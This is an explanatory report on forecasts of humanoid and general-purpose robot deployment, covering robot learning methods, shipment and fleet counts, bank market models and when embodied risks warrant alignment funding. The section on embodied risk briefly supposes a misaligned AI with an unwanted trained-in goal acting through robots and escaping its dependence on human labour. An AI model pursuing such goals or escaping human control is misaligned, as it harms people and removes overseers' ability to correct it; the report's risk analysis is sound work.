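# Forecasts of humanoid and general-purpose robot deployment, and when their risks call for alignment funding

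## What is being forecast, and what it means for a risk to be pressing

A humanoid robot is a machine with a broadly human upper body, built to work in places made for people. Manufacturers now sell thousands of them a year, and forecasts of what comes next differ widely. *Humanoids* (2025), a research summary from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, predicts more than 1 billion in use by 2050. Rodney Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, expects the dexterity of deployed robots, meaning their ability to handle varied objects with hands or grippers, to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Brooks's group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and he has a commercial stake because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

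The two statements are compatible if read strictly, since Brooks's prediction covers only ten years and Morgan Stanley expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s. Brooks and Morgan Stanley disagree about what happens after that. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that, within decades, humanoids will do people's manual work equally well for less money.

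The date when robots become common matters to anyone who funds AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. A robot gives an AI system a body that can hit, cut, carry or drop things. If millions of robots are twenty years away, the money may do more good elsewhere for now, but if they are eight years away, some of the alignment work may already be late.

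### Four overlapping types of robot

Factories already hold about 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), the industry's trade body. The IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice, this is usually an arm, fixed in place, that repeats a programmed motion. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. Almost half of the professional service robots sold in 2025 moved goods, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Robots that move goods typically have wheels and no hands.

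The IFR classes a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The robot doesn't need legs, so a torso on a wheeled base can qualify.

"General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a robot can learn, whatever its shape. The industry hopes to build robots that are both humanoid and general-purpose, a vision that IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) sums up as "general-purpose robots based on human motion mechanics". At present, few robots are both. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* describes several humanoids as having a single job, including Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries containers in warehouses. Fixed pairs of robot arms, which are not humanoid, have learned to fold clothes,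 insert connectors and prepare coffee.

A forecast for one type of robot therefore does not carry over to another. The recent advances came mainly from vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *HuGe* (2026) reports that these models have progressed rapidly in fixed one-armed and two-armed robots, and treats control of a whole humanoid body as a separate problem. A humanoid has to keep its balance while its legs, waist and arms move together, so good results from a fixed arm are weak evidence of when a humanoid will be ready for a hospital ward. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a review of 89 works, cite a test on the AgiBot X2 humanoid in which a system designed for walking and handling together averaged 78.0% success, against 56.7% for the strongest competing VLA.

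The meaning of "humanoid" may also change. Brooks expects manufacturers to give their humanoids wheels, then one arm or three, then simple two-fingered grippers, and to keep calling them humanoids. A forecast of a billion humanoids could then come true with machines quite unlike the ones its readers pictured. Conversely, humanoid sales could fall short of forecasts while general-purpose arms spread through kitchens and workshops.

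### How a current robot learns and works

Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on robot data until it outputs actions alongside or instead of text. The model can learn what a mug is from web data, but not how to pick one up, so most of the effort goes into training on robot data.

The most direct data come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, or moves a second copy of the robot's arms, while the system records the camera images and joint movements. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, says that people perform an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate it. One prominent model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Holson adds that the operator gets no force feedback at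 the wrists and no sense of touch, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and works to a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. This is enough for tasks such as handling towels. Recording is also expensive because it ties up a physical robot and a trained operator, as *Ego2Sim2Humanoid* (2026) points out.

Human video is cheaper to collect than teleoperated demonstrations, and developers now use it heavily. NVIDIA trained version N1.7 of GR00T, its open model for humanoids, on 20,000 hours of first-person footage. Footage contains no motor commands, so software must infer them. *EgoLoAF* (2026) presents a method that estimates the torso's motion from the camera's path and reconstructs the movement of both hands. A humanoid whose final training stage used only the converted footage performed nearly as well on four real-world tasks as with teleoperated training. Ken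 Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist quoted in Scientific American, doubts that video will be enough, because it doesn't show detailed motions and converting two dimensions to three is hard. The *EgoLoAF* results cover too few tasks to settle the question.

A robot can practise thousands of times faster in simulation than in a room, without breaking anything. But friction, soft materials and odd lighting make tasks that are easy in simulation fail in the real world, a problem engineers call the reality gap. *Ego2Sim2Humanoid* combines simulation with human recordings. Its pipeline reconstructs a recorded scene in a simulator, has a virtual humanoid carry out the task, and keeps the commands as training data if they moved the object and the robot stayed upright.

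A final round of training adapts the model to its job. One method, RECAP, trains the model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts, and teaches it how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

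While the robot is working, the model takes in camera images, the instruction and joint readings, and computes a chunk of H future actions, a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1), where t is the present step. Chunks are necessary because large VLAs compute only a few times a second, while motors need commands tens of times a second. In designs with smoother motion, the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next.

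A humanoid needs a faster layer of control beneath the slow model that interprets its surroundings. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's own account of its system, describes three levels. The slow model interprets the scene and the language and passes on a goal. A second network combines that goal with camera, touch and joint data to set target positions for every joint 200 times a second. A small third network tracks those targets 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. Figure trained this third network entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

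Many robots rely on people to help operate them. The IFR's September 2026 release describes most current humanoid applications as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation. The intervention rate, which is how often someone must help, correct or take over per hour or per task, is therefore the measure to watch. A robot that needs help every ten minutes is a different product from one that needs it once a month, but each counts as one unit in sales figures.

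### Shipments, fleet and productive deployment

Shipments are the robots delivered in a period, whatever their use. The fleet is all robots in service at one time:

fleet at year's end = fleet a year earlier + shipments − robots retired

Productive deployment covers only robots that do paid work for a customer, not those used for research, data collection, shows or trials. The figures below are illustrative and describe an imaginary manufacturer.

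| Year | Shipments | Retired | Fleet at year's end | In productive deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,900 | 400 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 400 | 6,500 | 1,300 |

At the end of the third year, the company could truthfully announce 7,000 robots delivered to date, 4,000 delivered this year, 6,500 in service or 1,300 at work. Only the last figure shows that customers will pay for the robots' work. Today's market has a similar gap between robots sold and robots at work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data, as The Straits Times reports.

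Forecasters switch between these measures, sometimes within one bank. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1 billion humanoids refers to the fleet in use. Its projection that China could ship 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030, reported in NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030*, counts annual shipments and excludes prototypes and robots that companies build for their own use. Comparing the two figures requires an estimate of how long a humanoid lasts. If we assume ten years for illustration, manufacturers must deliver 100 million a year just to maintain a fleet of 1 billion.

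### Four kinds of embodied risk

Embodied risk is the risk of harm that arises because an AI system controls a machine that can act physically. This excludes bad advice from a chatbot and accidents with a robot arm that replays a fixed program. Embodied harms differ in how they come about and in which count of robots they depend on.

**Injury by a single robot.** A robot may fall on someone, grip too hard or spill boiling water. Walking robots are the most dangerous, because their motors pump in energy to keep them upright, and their legs can lash out in a fall. Brooks points out that doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so a full-size robot can be dangerous even if a half-size model seems harmless. The energy of a fall depends on mass times height, so it becomes sixteen times as great. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size robot that is walking.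 The risk grows with the hours that robots spend near people, so a thousand robots in homes may pose a greater risk than ten thousand behind factory fences.

Copies of a model share its errors, so one fault can affect many robots. OpenVLA and π0 both succeeded in more than 90% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, but Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which their success rate fell to 0% when testers moved objects slightly. A newer model, π0.5, did better, but its success rate was still only 38% on one group of tasks. A change that causes one copy to fail is likely to cause the same failure in every copy that encounters it. A faulty update could also affect every copy overnight, as could an unwanted goal that the model had picked up in training, which is the case that most concerns alignment researchers.

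Robots with the same average failure rate can pose different risks, depending on whether they fail separately or together. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day (illustrative figures). If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and hospitals, insurers and engineers can learn from the regular failures. If all the robots fail together or not at all, there are no failures for about 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 fail at once. The risk of a shared failure therefore depends on how many robots run the same software, and a long record without failures is only weak evidence of safety.

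**Deliberate misuse.** An owner may order a robot to do harm, or an intruder may take control of it. Many robots depend on remote computers, and intruders can get in through the network. Maakindustrie's *IFR*, a trade-press summary of the federation's trends for 2026, passes on expert warnings of more cyber attacks on robot controllers and cloud platforms. Governments have begun to act on worries about foreign robots. IFR (2026) told its members that in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission put foreign-produced advanced robotic devices on its Covered List of equipment it considers a national-security risk, which restricted their import and sale. Misuse could happen without mass deployment, because a few capable robots would be enough, and a research robot is as useful to an intruder as one doing paid work.

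**Robots could end AI systems' dependence on human labour.** No AI system can currently keep itself running. People build the power stations, replace the failed servers, make the chips and drive the lorries, and if they stopped, the system would stop too. This dependence limits what a badly misaligned system could do on its own, but only partly, because software can already pay or persuade people to act for it. Robots that could do all this work, including repairing other robots, would remove the limit. The relevant measure for this risk is how many robots do productive work across whole supply chains. That includes specialised machines that aren't humanoid, which might contribute a great deal, but not robots used only for trade fair demonstrations.

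### When a risk is pressing

Call exposure the point at which enough robots are in the right places for a given harm to be serious. Lead time is the number of years between the start of safety research and the arrival of its results in robots on sale. A risk is pressing once the time left before exposure is no longer than the lead time of the safety work:

pressing if T ≤ L, where T is the years left before exposure and L is the lead time

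Suppose exposure to some harm is ten years away. If the safety work takes twelve years, the risk is pressing today and the work is already two years late. If it takes six, lead time alone gives no reason to start for another four years. Both lead times are illustrative, and measured ones are hard to find. The closest thing to an estimate is Brooks's remark that dexterity still needs plenty of research, then years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, then more years to reach systems that customers can use. Safety methods would go through much the same stages, and some must then be added to technical standards. The lead time will also depend on the remedy, because a software fix can reach robots already in service through an update, while a lighter frame or a safer way of falling has to wait for the next generation of hardware.

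A minor harm due next year can be pressing while a catastrophic one thirty years away is not, though a funder might still reasonably spend on the catastrophic one. Because nobody knows T, whether a risk is pressing can be expressed as a probability instead of a yes or no. Someone who sees a 20% chance of exposure within the lead time should also put the chance that the risk is pressing now at 20%, and then ask whether the harm is bad enough, and the research cheap enough, to justify starting at those odds.

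## How banks, analysts and manufacturers project the robot fleet

Any estimate of when there will be enough robots to do serious harm starts from a market forecast. Investment banks publish most of these forecasts, and market-research firms and consultancies the rest. The highest forecast for humanoids delivered in 2030 is about six times the lowest, and for 2035 it is more than forty times the lowest.

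### Forecasts for 2030 and later

Morgan Stanley, which forecasts a billion humanoids by 2050, expects 13 million in use by 2035, mostly in commercial and industrial settings, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*. Zhang (2025) reports in *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says* that UBS expects far fewer, with 2 million at work within a decade and more than 300 million by 2050. Bank of America estimates that 3 billion will be in operation by 2060, according to Huskey and Cook (2026) in *Physical AI, part 2*.

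Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts almost 650 million humanoids by 2050. The bank's forecast of 4 billion "AI-robots" for the same year is broader, covering AI-enabled machines that move, including those that clean, drive and deliver. Citi expects 1.3 billion of these by 2035 and calls this a four-fold increase, which implies a starting count of more than 300 million.

Other forecasters count yearly deliveries. Goldman Sachs now expects 890,000 in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035, according to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones que ya eligió a sus acciones*. Before revising its forecast in the summer of 2026, the bank expected 256,000 and 1.4 million. The 6.5 million figure is for 2035 alone, since that many robots at the bank's average 2035 price of $21,349 come to $139 billion, almost exactly the $138.3 billion it gives for that year's market. Some press accounts,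 such as *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026), read as if 6.5 million were the total built by 2035.

Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI part 2* forecasts 1.2 million shipments in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030, and Omdia, another market-research firm, expects nearly 2.6 million in 2035, as Gizmochina reports. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) gives a baseline and an optimistic case. Interact Analysis counts only robots delivered for real-world applications, excluding research, data collection and entertainment. In *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*, its analyst Wang (2026) expects over 700,000 of them in 2035 and a commercial turning point some time after 2032. J.P. Morgan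 forecasts only US production, according to The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*.

| Forecaster | Measure | 2030 | 2035 | Long range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Shipments in the year | over 510,000 | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Shipments in the year | 890,000 | 6.5 million | – |
| Bank of America Institute | Shipments in the year | 1.2 million | 10 million | – |
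| Roland Berger, baseline | Shipments in the year | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million (2050) |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | Shipments in the year | 3 million | 30 million | 200 million (2050) |
| Omdia | Shipments in the year | – | nearly 2.6 million | – |
| Interact Analysis | Shipments for real-world use | – | over 700,000 | – |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | Shipments to customers | 446,000 | – | – |
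| J.P. Morgan, US only | Production in the year | 300,000–400,000 | about 1.5 million | – |
| UBS | Shipments in the year | – | – | 86 million (2050) |
| UBS | Fleet | – | 2 million | over 300 million (2050) |
| Morgan Stanley | Fleet | – | 13 million | over 1 billion (2050) |
| Citi | Fleet | – | – | almost 650 million (2050) |
| Bank of America | Fleet | – | – | 3 billion (2060) |

The two national forecasts for 2030 add up to between 750,000 and 850,000 robots. This is close to Goldman's world total and well above IDC's, although one counts sales and the other production.

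Banks have mostly revised their figures upwards. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 shipments in China from 14,000 at the start of the year to 50,000 by June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again, driven by scaling* (2026). Goldman's new base case is close to its previous optimistic one, for reasons that include better AI models, more funding, government support and company plans for larger-scale production. Bank of America has moved less. Its 2025 forecast already had sales reaching 1 million a year by 2030, according to OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060*.

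These revisions show that manufacturers are selling robots faster than banks expected, but they are weaker evidence that the robots are worth their cost. Wang found that only about a tenth of the robots made in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly in small trials that subsidies or strategic investors paid for. He argues that humanoids cannot yet combine working without help, paying for themselves and handling more than one kind of task, and he expects most near-term deployments to remain semi-autonomous.

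Interact Analysis's forecast of a $15 billion market in 2035 implies an average price of about $21,000 a robot, the same as Goldman's. But Goldman expects about nine times as many robots. Interact's narrower definition, which leaves out robots used in laboratories, shows and data collection, can explain only part of the gap. For both forecasts to be right, those uses would have to account for almost nine in ten of the humanoids shipped in 2035, which is hard to believe because those markets are small. Even Interact's forecast requires deliveries to grow by about 80% a year for ten years, from about 2,000 robots in real-world use in 2025.

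### How a market model works

The long-range forecasts treat humanoids as a substitute for labour. In *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, a conversation between two Morgan Stanley analysts, Jonas and Zhong (2025) start from 4 billion workers at about $10,000 a year each, or $40 trillion in total. Jonas considers this a better guide to the economic potential than the number of robots times their price. According to *MetaTrend Robotics* (Diamandis, 2024), a promotional report, the bank's earlier model projected 63 million humanoids in the United States by 2050, potentially affecting 75% of occupations and 40% of employees. Since 63 million is also about 40% of the roughly 158 million people with jobs in the United States, the model seems to assume about one robot for each affected worker.

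A simple model of this kind needs four inputs:

robots in use = W × s × c ÷ k

Here W is the number of workers, s is the share whose jobs a humanoid could do, c is the share of those jobs that robots have taken over so far, and k is the number of workers that one robot replaces. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few buyers remain. The standard formula is

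c(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the year in which robots have taken over half of the suitable jobs and r sets how steep the curve is. The share that robots take over in a single year is about r × c × (1 − c), which is small when few robots exist and largest at the halfway point.

Suppose that W is 4 billion, s is 40%, k is 1, r is 0.34 and m is 2049. Apart from the number of workers, these inputs are illustrative. They give 14 million robots in 2035 and 935 million in 2050, close to Morgan Stanley's 13 million in use in 2035 and its 930 million industrial and commercial humanoids in 2050. Changing one input at a time gives:

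| Change | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 million | 72 million | 935 million |
| Humanoids suit 20% of jobs, not 40% | 7 million | 36 million | 467 million |
| Each robot replaces two workers | 7 million | 36 million | 467 million |
| Halfway point five years later, in 2054 | 2.5 million | 14 million | 327 million |
| Halfway point five years earlier, in 2044 | 72 million | 327 million | 1.4 billion |

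Halving the share of suitable jobs halves the total in every year. A five-year delay cuts the 2050 total by about two-thirds and the 2035 total by more than four-fifths. The delayed curve comes close to UBS's forecast of 2 million in 2035 and over 300 million in 2050. In this model, the two banks disagree by only about five years on timing, even though their 2050 totals differ by several hundred million robots. That is a much smaller disagreement than the totals suggest for someone deciding when to start safety research.

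Better robots can also reduce the number needed. A robot that works two shifts and replaces two people halves the number required for a given amount of work, though its lower cost may bring in new customers. A count of robots is therefore an imperfect guide to how much physical work AI systems control.

The halfway year depends mainly on when a robot's work becomes cheaper than a person's. The cost of getting one hour of human work from a robot is

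(P ÷ H + m₁ + a × w) ÷ v

where P is the purchase price, H is the hours the robot works before it wears out, m₁ is energy and maintenance per hour, a is the fraction of a helper's time that the robot needs, w is the helper's hourly wage, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person's. Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for a robot priced at $20,000 to $30,000. The following figures are illustrative:

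| Case | Cost of one hour of human work |
|---|---|
| $30,000 robot, 15,000 working hours, $1 an hour to run, no helper, human speed | $3 |
| Same robot at half human speed | $6 |
| Also needs six minutes of help an hour, at a wage of $20 | $10 |
| Also wears out after 3,000 hours | $26 |

The purchase price is the same in all four cases, but differences in speed, wear and the need for help move the result from a small fraction of a warehouse wage in a rich country to more than many such wages. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume applications, although an owner can replace a hand without replacing the robot. The firm also estimates that the cost of critical parts, such as the actuators that drive the joints, must fall by 50% to 90%. It estimates that software and the wider supply and regulatory system are three to five years behind the hardware.

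J.P. Morgan estimates that robot costs are already close to those of human labour and that robots working several shifts could save a customer about $100,000 a year. Laurente-Ticong points out in *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035* that the saving depends on having enough work to keep the robot busy. The same article cites a 2026 Capgemini survey covering 16 countries, in which only 3% of organisations were expanding humanoid deployments across several operations or sites and another 9% reported limited use. If costs were as close as the bank estimates, more companies would probably be expanding by now, though production shortages may explain part of the delay.

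Forecasters also disagree about what a humanoid costs today. Morgan Stanley estimated about $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024, falling to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050, when it expects prices as low as $15,000 in poorer countries. Goldman puts the 2025 average at $41,788, but that covers all models, including small ones that researchers and hobbyists buy. It expects the most capable robots to cost about $50,000 even in 2035, when simple ones may cost less than $10,000.

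The mix of robot sizes also matters for safety, because lighter robots do less damage when they fall and can do less of the heavy work an economy depends on. Roland Berger's component figures imply that about half of the 30 million robots in its optimistic case for 2035 would be compact models weighing 30 to 40 kg, and the other half full-size machines weighing 65 to 80 kg.

### Factories and homes

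Bank of America projects about 3 billion robots in 2060, with 62% of them, or nearly 1.9 billion, in homes. Morgan Stanley projects about 1 billion in 2050, with only 80 million in homes. The two forecasts are close outside homes, at about 1.1 billion and 930 million, so household robots account for most of the difference between the two totals.

Labour substitution works less well as a model for homes, because families do most housework without pay and there is no wage to compare with a robot's price. Morgan Stanley instead ties ownership to income. It estimates that about 10% of American households could have a humanoid by 2050 if prices fall as it expects, including 33% of those earning more than $200,000 a year and 3% of those earning between $50,000 and $75,000. It assumes at most one robot per home. It also expects a general-purpose home robot to need about another decade of technical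 progress, followed by lower prices and acceptance by regulators and the public.

Bank of America's analysts expect ageing populations and labour shortages to make humanoids attractive before they fully match human ability, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*. The comparison with cars is useful because households also buy cars without expecting them to earn a wage. But a car does something its owner cannot do, while a household robot competes with the owner's spare time, paid cleaners and cheap single-purpose machines.

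The ten years between the two dates explain some of the gap. The number of home robots would have to grow by about 37% a year to get from Morgan Stanley's figure for 2050 to Bank of America's for 2060. Young markets can grow that fast, but sustaining that rate with hundreds of millions of robots already in homes would require enormous factories.

Both banks expect the first large deployments to be in industry. Bank of America cites a Counterpoint Research projection that 72% of installations will be in warehousing and logistics, the car industry and other manufacturing by 2027. Lichtenberg describes the household humanoid as "a 2040s story". Some companies are moving earlier. 1X, a Norwegian start-up, offers a household robot for $499 a month. Injuries in homes could therefore begin long before either bank's household forecast comes true.

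### Converting shipments into a fleet

Bank of America's forecast provides a worked example. Its shipments rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, and steady growth between those years requires a yearly rate of

(1,200,000 ÷ 90,000)^(1/4) − 1 = 91%

Lichtenberg gives an annual growth rate of 86% for this period, but that is the rate for the bank's longer forecast, from 20,000 in 2025 to 10 million in 2035. At 91% a year, shipments over five years are about 90,000, 172,000, 329,000, 628,000 and 1.2 million, a total of 2.4 million.

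If the forecast is right, about half the fleet at the end of 2030 will have been in service for less than a year, and the newest models will have almost no record of accidents to learn from. Because the fleet is growing so fast, few of the robots will be old, so retirements hardly affect the total.

Three paths can be built from the published forecasts:

- The low path starts from UBS's forecast of 30,000 robots in 2026, which From the Trenches World Report reproduced from a bank note, and grows by 40% a year, the rate that UBS expects up to 2050.
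- The middle path follows IDC from 18,000 robots in 2025 to 510,000 in 2030, then grows steadily to Omdia's 2.6 million in 2035.
- The high path follows Bank of America.

Each path assumes that growth is steady between the published figures and that robots last five years, an illustrative lifespan. The fleet at the end of 2035 therefore consists of the robots delivered from 2031 to 2035.

| Path | Shipments in 2030 | Fleet, end of 2030 | Shipments in 2035 | Fleet, end of 2035 |
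|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 115,000 | 0.3 million | 0.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Middle | 510,000 | 1 million | 2.6 million | 7.5 million |
| High | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 10 million | 25 million |

If no robots wore out, the 2035 fleets would be 2.1 million, 8.5 million and 28 million. The choice of forecast therefore matters much more than the assumed lifetime, at least until growth slows.

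On the middle path, humanoids would outnumber today's 5 million industrial robots in about 2034. This path lies between the other two in ratio terms, and several banks' forecasts are above it. Morgan Stanley forecasts 13 million robots and Goldman's shipment forecasts imply 17 million, both between the middle and high paths. Roland Berger's baseline is close to the high path, and its optimistic case would give more than 70 million robots in 2035.

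The low path probably starts too low, since Morgan Stanley now expects 50,000 shipments in 2026 from China alone. The low path's 2035 figure could still be right, because demand from laboratories, entertainers and data collectors could be satisfied within a few years, and growth would then slow until robots could do more paid work.

All three paths count every humanoid, whatever its use. Interact Analysis gives a lower estimate for robots doing real work, with 700,000 deliveries in 2035. If deliveries grew steadily to that level, they would total about 1.6 million over the whole period. The total would be lower if growth picked up only after 2032. For a funder concerned with robots that can replace human labour, even the low path may therefore be too high for 2035. The count of all humanoids still matters for the risk of faults in shared software.

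### What manufacturers promised and delivered

Manufacturers' targets are often far above the forecasts for the same period. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025 but missed the target, according to Stino (2026) in *13 Millionen Roboter bis 2035*. Early in 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said production would rise to between 50,000 and 100,000 in 2026, but he has since said that nobody can reliably predict the 2026 rate.

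Omdia's rankings put a rough upper limit on how many robots Tesla and its American rival Figure shipped in 2025. AgiBot shipped 39% of the roughly 13,000 robots and Unitree 32%, so all other companies together shipped fewer than 4,000. NDTV reports that Figure came seventh and Tesla ninth. Tesla cannot have shipped more than any of the six companies ranked between it and Unitree, so its total was at most about 540. By the same reasoning, Figure's was at most about 750. Shipment figures can exclude robots that a company keeps for its own factories, but Tesla would have had to keep thousands to come near its goal.

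In the table below, the targets for Boston Dynamics and UBTECH come from the UBS note, and the Unitree figures come from Dünya's *Goldman Sachs pazar hedefini 6 kat büyüttü*. The investor article *Humanoide Roboter Aktien* (2026) gives Tesla's latest delivery date.

| Company | Target | Outcome or latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 made in 2025 | Missed; at most about 540 shipped |
| Tesla | 50,000–100,000 made in 2026 | Customer deliveries now expected at the end of 2027 |
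| Figure | Over 1,000 made in 2026, over 10,000 in 2027 | At most about 750 shipped in 2025 |
| Unitree | 20,000 made in 2026 | About 5,500 shipped in 2025 |
| UBTECH | Capacity of 10,000 a year in 2026 | Part of the fewer than 4,000 shipped in 2025 by all makers outside the top two |
| Boston Dynamics | Capacity of 30,000 a year in 2028 | First commercial use of its Atlas robot |

AgiBot, the largest supplier in Omdia's count, shipped more than 5,100 humanoids in 2025, including wheeled and half-size models. It led Tesla and Figure because customers could already buy its robots, many of them for research, education or data collection.

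A capacity target is a weaker commitment than a production target, because a factory line can stand idle if the robots are not good enough or the parts don't arrive. By the end of 2026, Tesla intends to have a line at its factory in Fremont, California, that can make 1 million robots a year. It is also building a second factory in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million a year, the number Bank of America expects to be shipped worldwide in 2035. The Standard reports that J.P. Morgan sees hands, actuators, the robot's "brain" and production capacity as the bottlenecks.

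J.P. Morgan's forecast depends heavily on Tesla. The bank names five main American makers and reports that most of the other four aim to make 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year. If all four reached 30,000, they would make 120,000 a year together. Tesla, newcomers or later expansions would have to supply another 180,000 to 280,000 to reach the bank's figure for 2030. Given Tesla's record, the American part of the 2030 forecasts deserves less confidence than the Chinese part, where manufacturers already deliver thousands of robots a year.

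### What forecasters stand to gain

Investment banks earn money when clients trade shares and when companies hire them to sell new ones. Humanoid makers are beginning to bring them this business. UBTECH has been listed in Hong Kong since late 2023, and *Humanoide Roboter Aktien* reports that Agility Robotics began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. A forecast of a huge market makes these shares easier to sell, whether or not the analyst intends it.

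Banks often publish forecasts alongside investment advice. XYZ's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reports that when the bank raised its forecast for China in June 2026, it also raised its target price for Leaderdrive, a maker of precision robot parts, from 269 to 464 yuan. 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用* reports that Goldman gave its clients a list of companies likely to benefit. J.P. Morgan named the parts suppliers it favours, and Zhong told Morgan Stanley's listeners that it was "not too early to invest in this mega trend". Forecasts that are too high are better for business than forecasts that are too low, though none of this proves that an analyst inflated a number.

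Consultancies and research firms also need customers. Roland Berger tells parts suppliers that speed will be critical, and it sells advice on entering new markets. IDC follows its forecast with a warning that the window for late entrants is narrowing and an offer of advisory services. But Interact Analysis, which sells research to the same industry, published the most cautious forecast for 2035, so a commercial interest does not determine the result.

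The forecasters acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. Jonas admits that scenarios for 2050 contain "a lot of false precision that could be dangerous", and Zhong thinks it may take five to ten years before a humanoid is safe and useful enough for the home. Roland Berger calls the timing of large-scale adoption uncertain. *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* reports that Goldman also sees a risk of slower growth if developers of powerful AI voluntarily limit their work because of safety concerns.

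Recent errors have run in both directions, so they do not support discounting every forecast. Morgan Stanley's first forecast for 2026 now looks much too low, while Tesla's production targets were much too high. Forecasts for the next year or two are also tested early, because analysts must revise them publicly when shipments come in. Nobody can check a figure for 2050 or 2060 until long after investors have traded on it, and different assumptions about jobs and homes can change totals that far ahead by a billion robots or more.

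## What shipment counts show, and what the robots are used for

Several research firms and the IFR count the humanoids that manufacturers have delivered. Their totals for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 20,000, mostly because they differ in what they count. In every total, only a small share of the robots do useful work.

### Why the counts for 2025 differ

TechNode (2026) reported in early January that Omdia expected 2025 shipments to reach about 13,000. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research reports 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. IDC's total was about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026), and Interact Analysis puts production at over 20,000. The lowest figure comes from the IFR, which first collected data on humanoids in 2026.

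| Counter | Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | Sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | Shipments, estimated just after the year ended |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | Installations |
| IDC | about 18,000 | Shipments of all sizes |
| Interact Analysis | over 20,000 | Robots produced |

Interact's figure may be the highest because a count of production can include robots that the maker still has in stock or keeps for its own use. Counts for individual manufacturers can also differ. Omdia and IDC nearly agree on AgiBot, at 5,168 and about 5,200, but for Unitree, Omdia gives 4,200 and Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) gives over 5,500. Using the higher figure would raise Omdia's total to about 14,300, so Unitree alone could account for a quarter of the gap between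 Omdia and IDC.

The IFR's definition is much narrower. The figure in its September 2026 release on service robots covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm meant for uses other than research and entertainment. According to the Straits Times, the count also excludes consumer and military models. The IFR invites suppliers to take part in a survey and does not scale up their answers to the whole industry, so the true number in this category could be higher.

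However, 7,000 is probably too high an estimate of robots at work. The IFR's count excludes research robots, yet Bieller said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and data collectors. The most likely explanation is that the IFR classifies robots by the use their makers intend, not by what buyers do with them. Interact estimates that about 2,000 robots are in real-world use.

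IDC's data also fit poorly with the IFR's total of 7,000 full-size robots. *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2026) reports that AgiBot delivered 1,300 full-size humanoids in 2025, more than any other company. At least six companies would have to sell about that many each to reach 7,000. Full-size models also brought in about $183 million, or 41.6% of the $440 million in revenue that IDC counted. For 7,000 robots, that averages $26,000 each, only slightly more than the $23,000 average for smaller models, although IDC says that full-size robots sell for higher prices.

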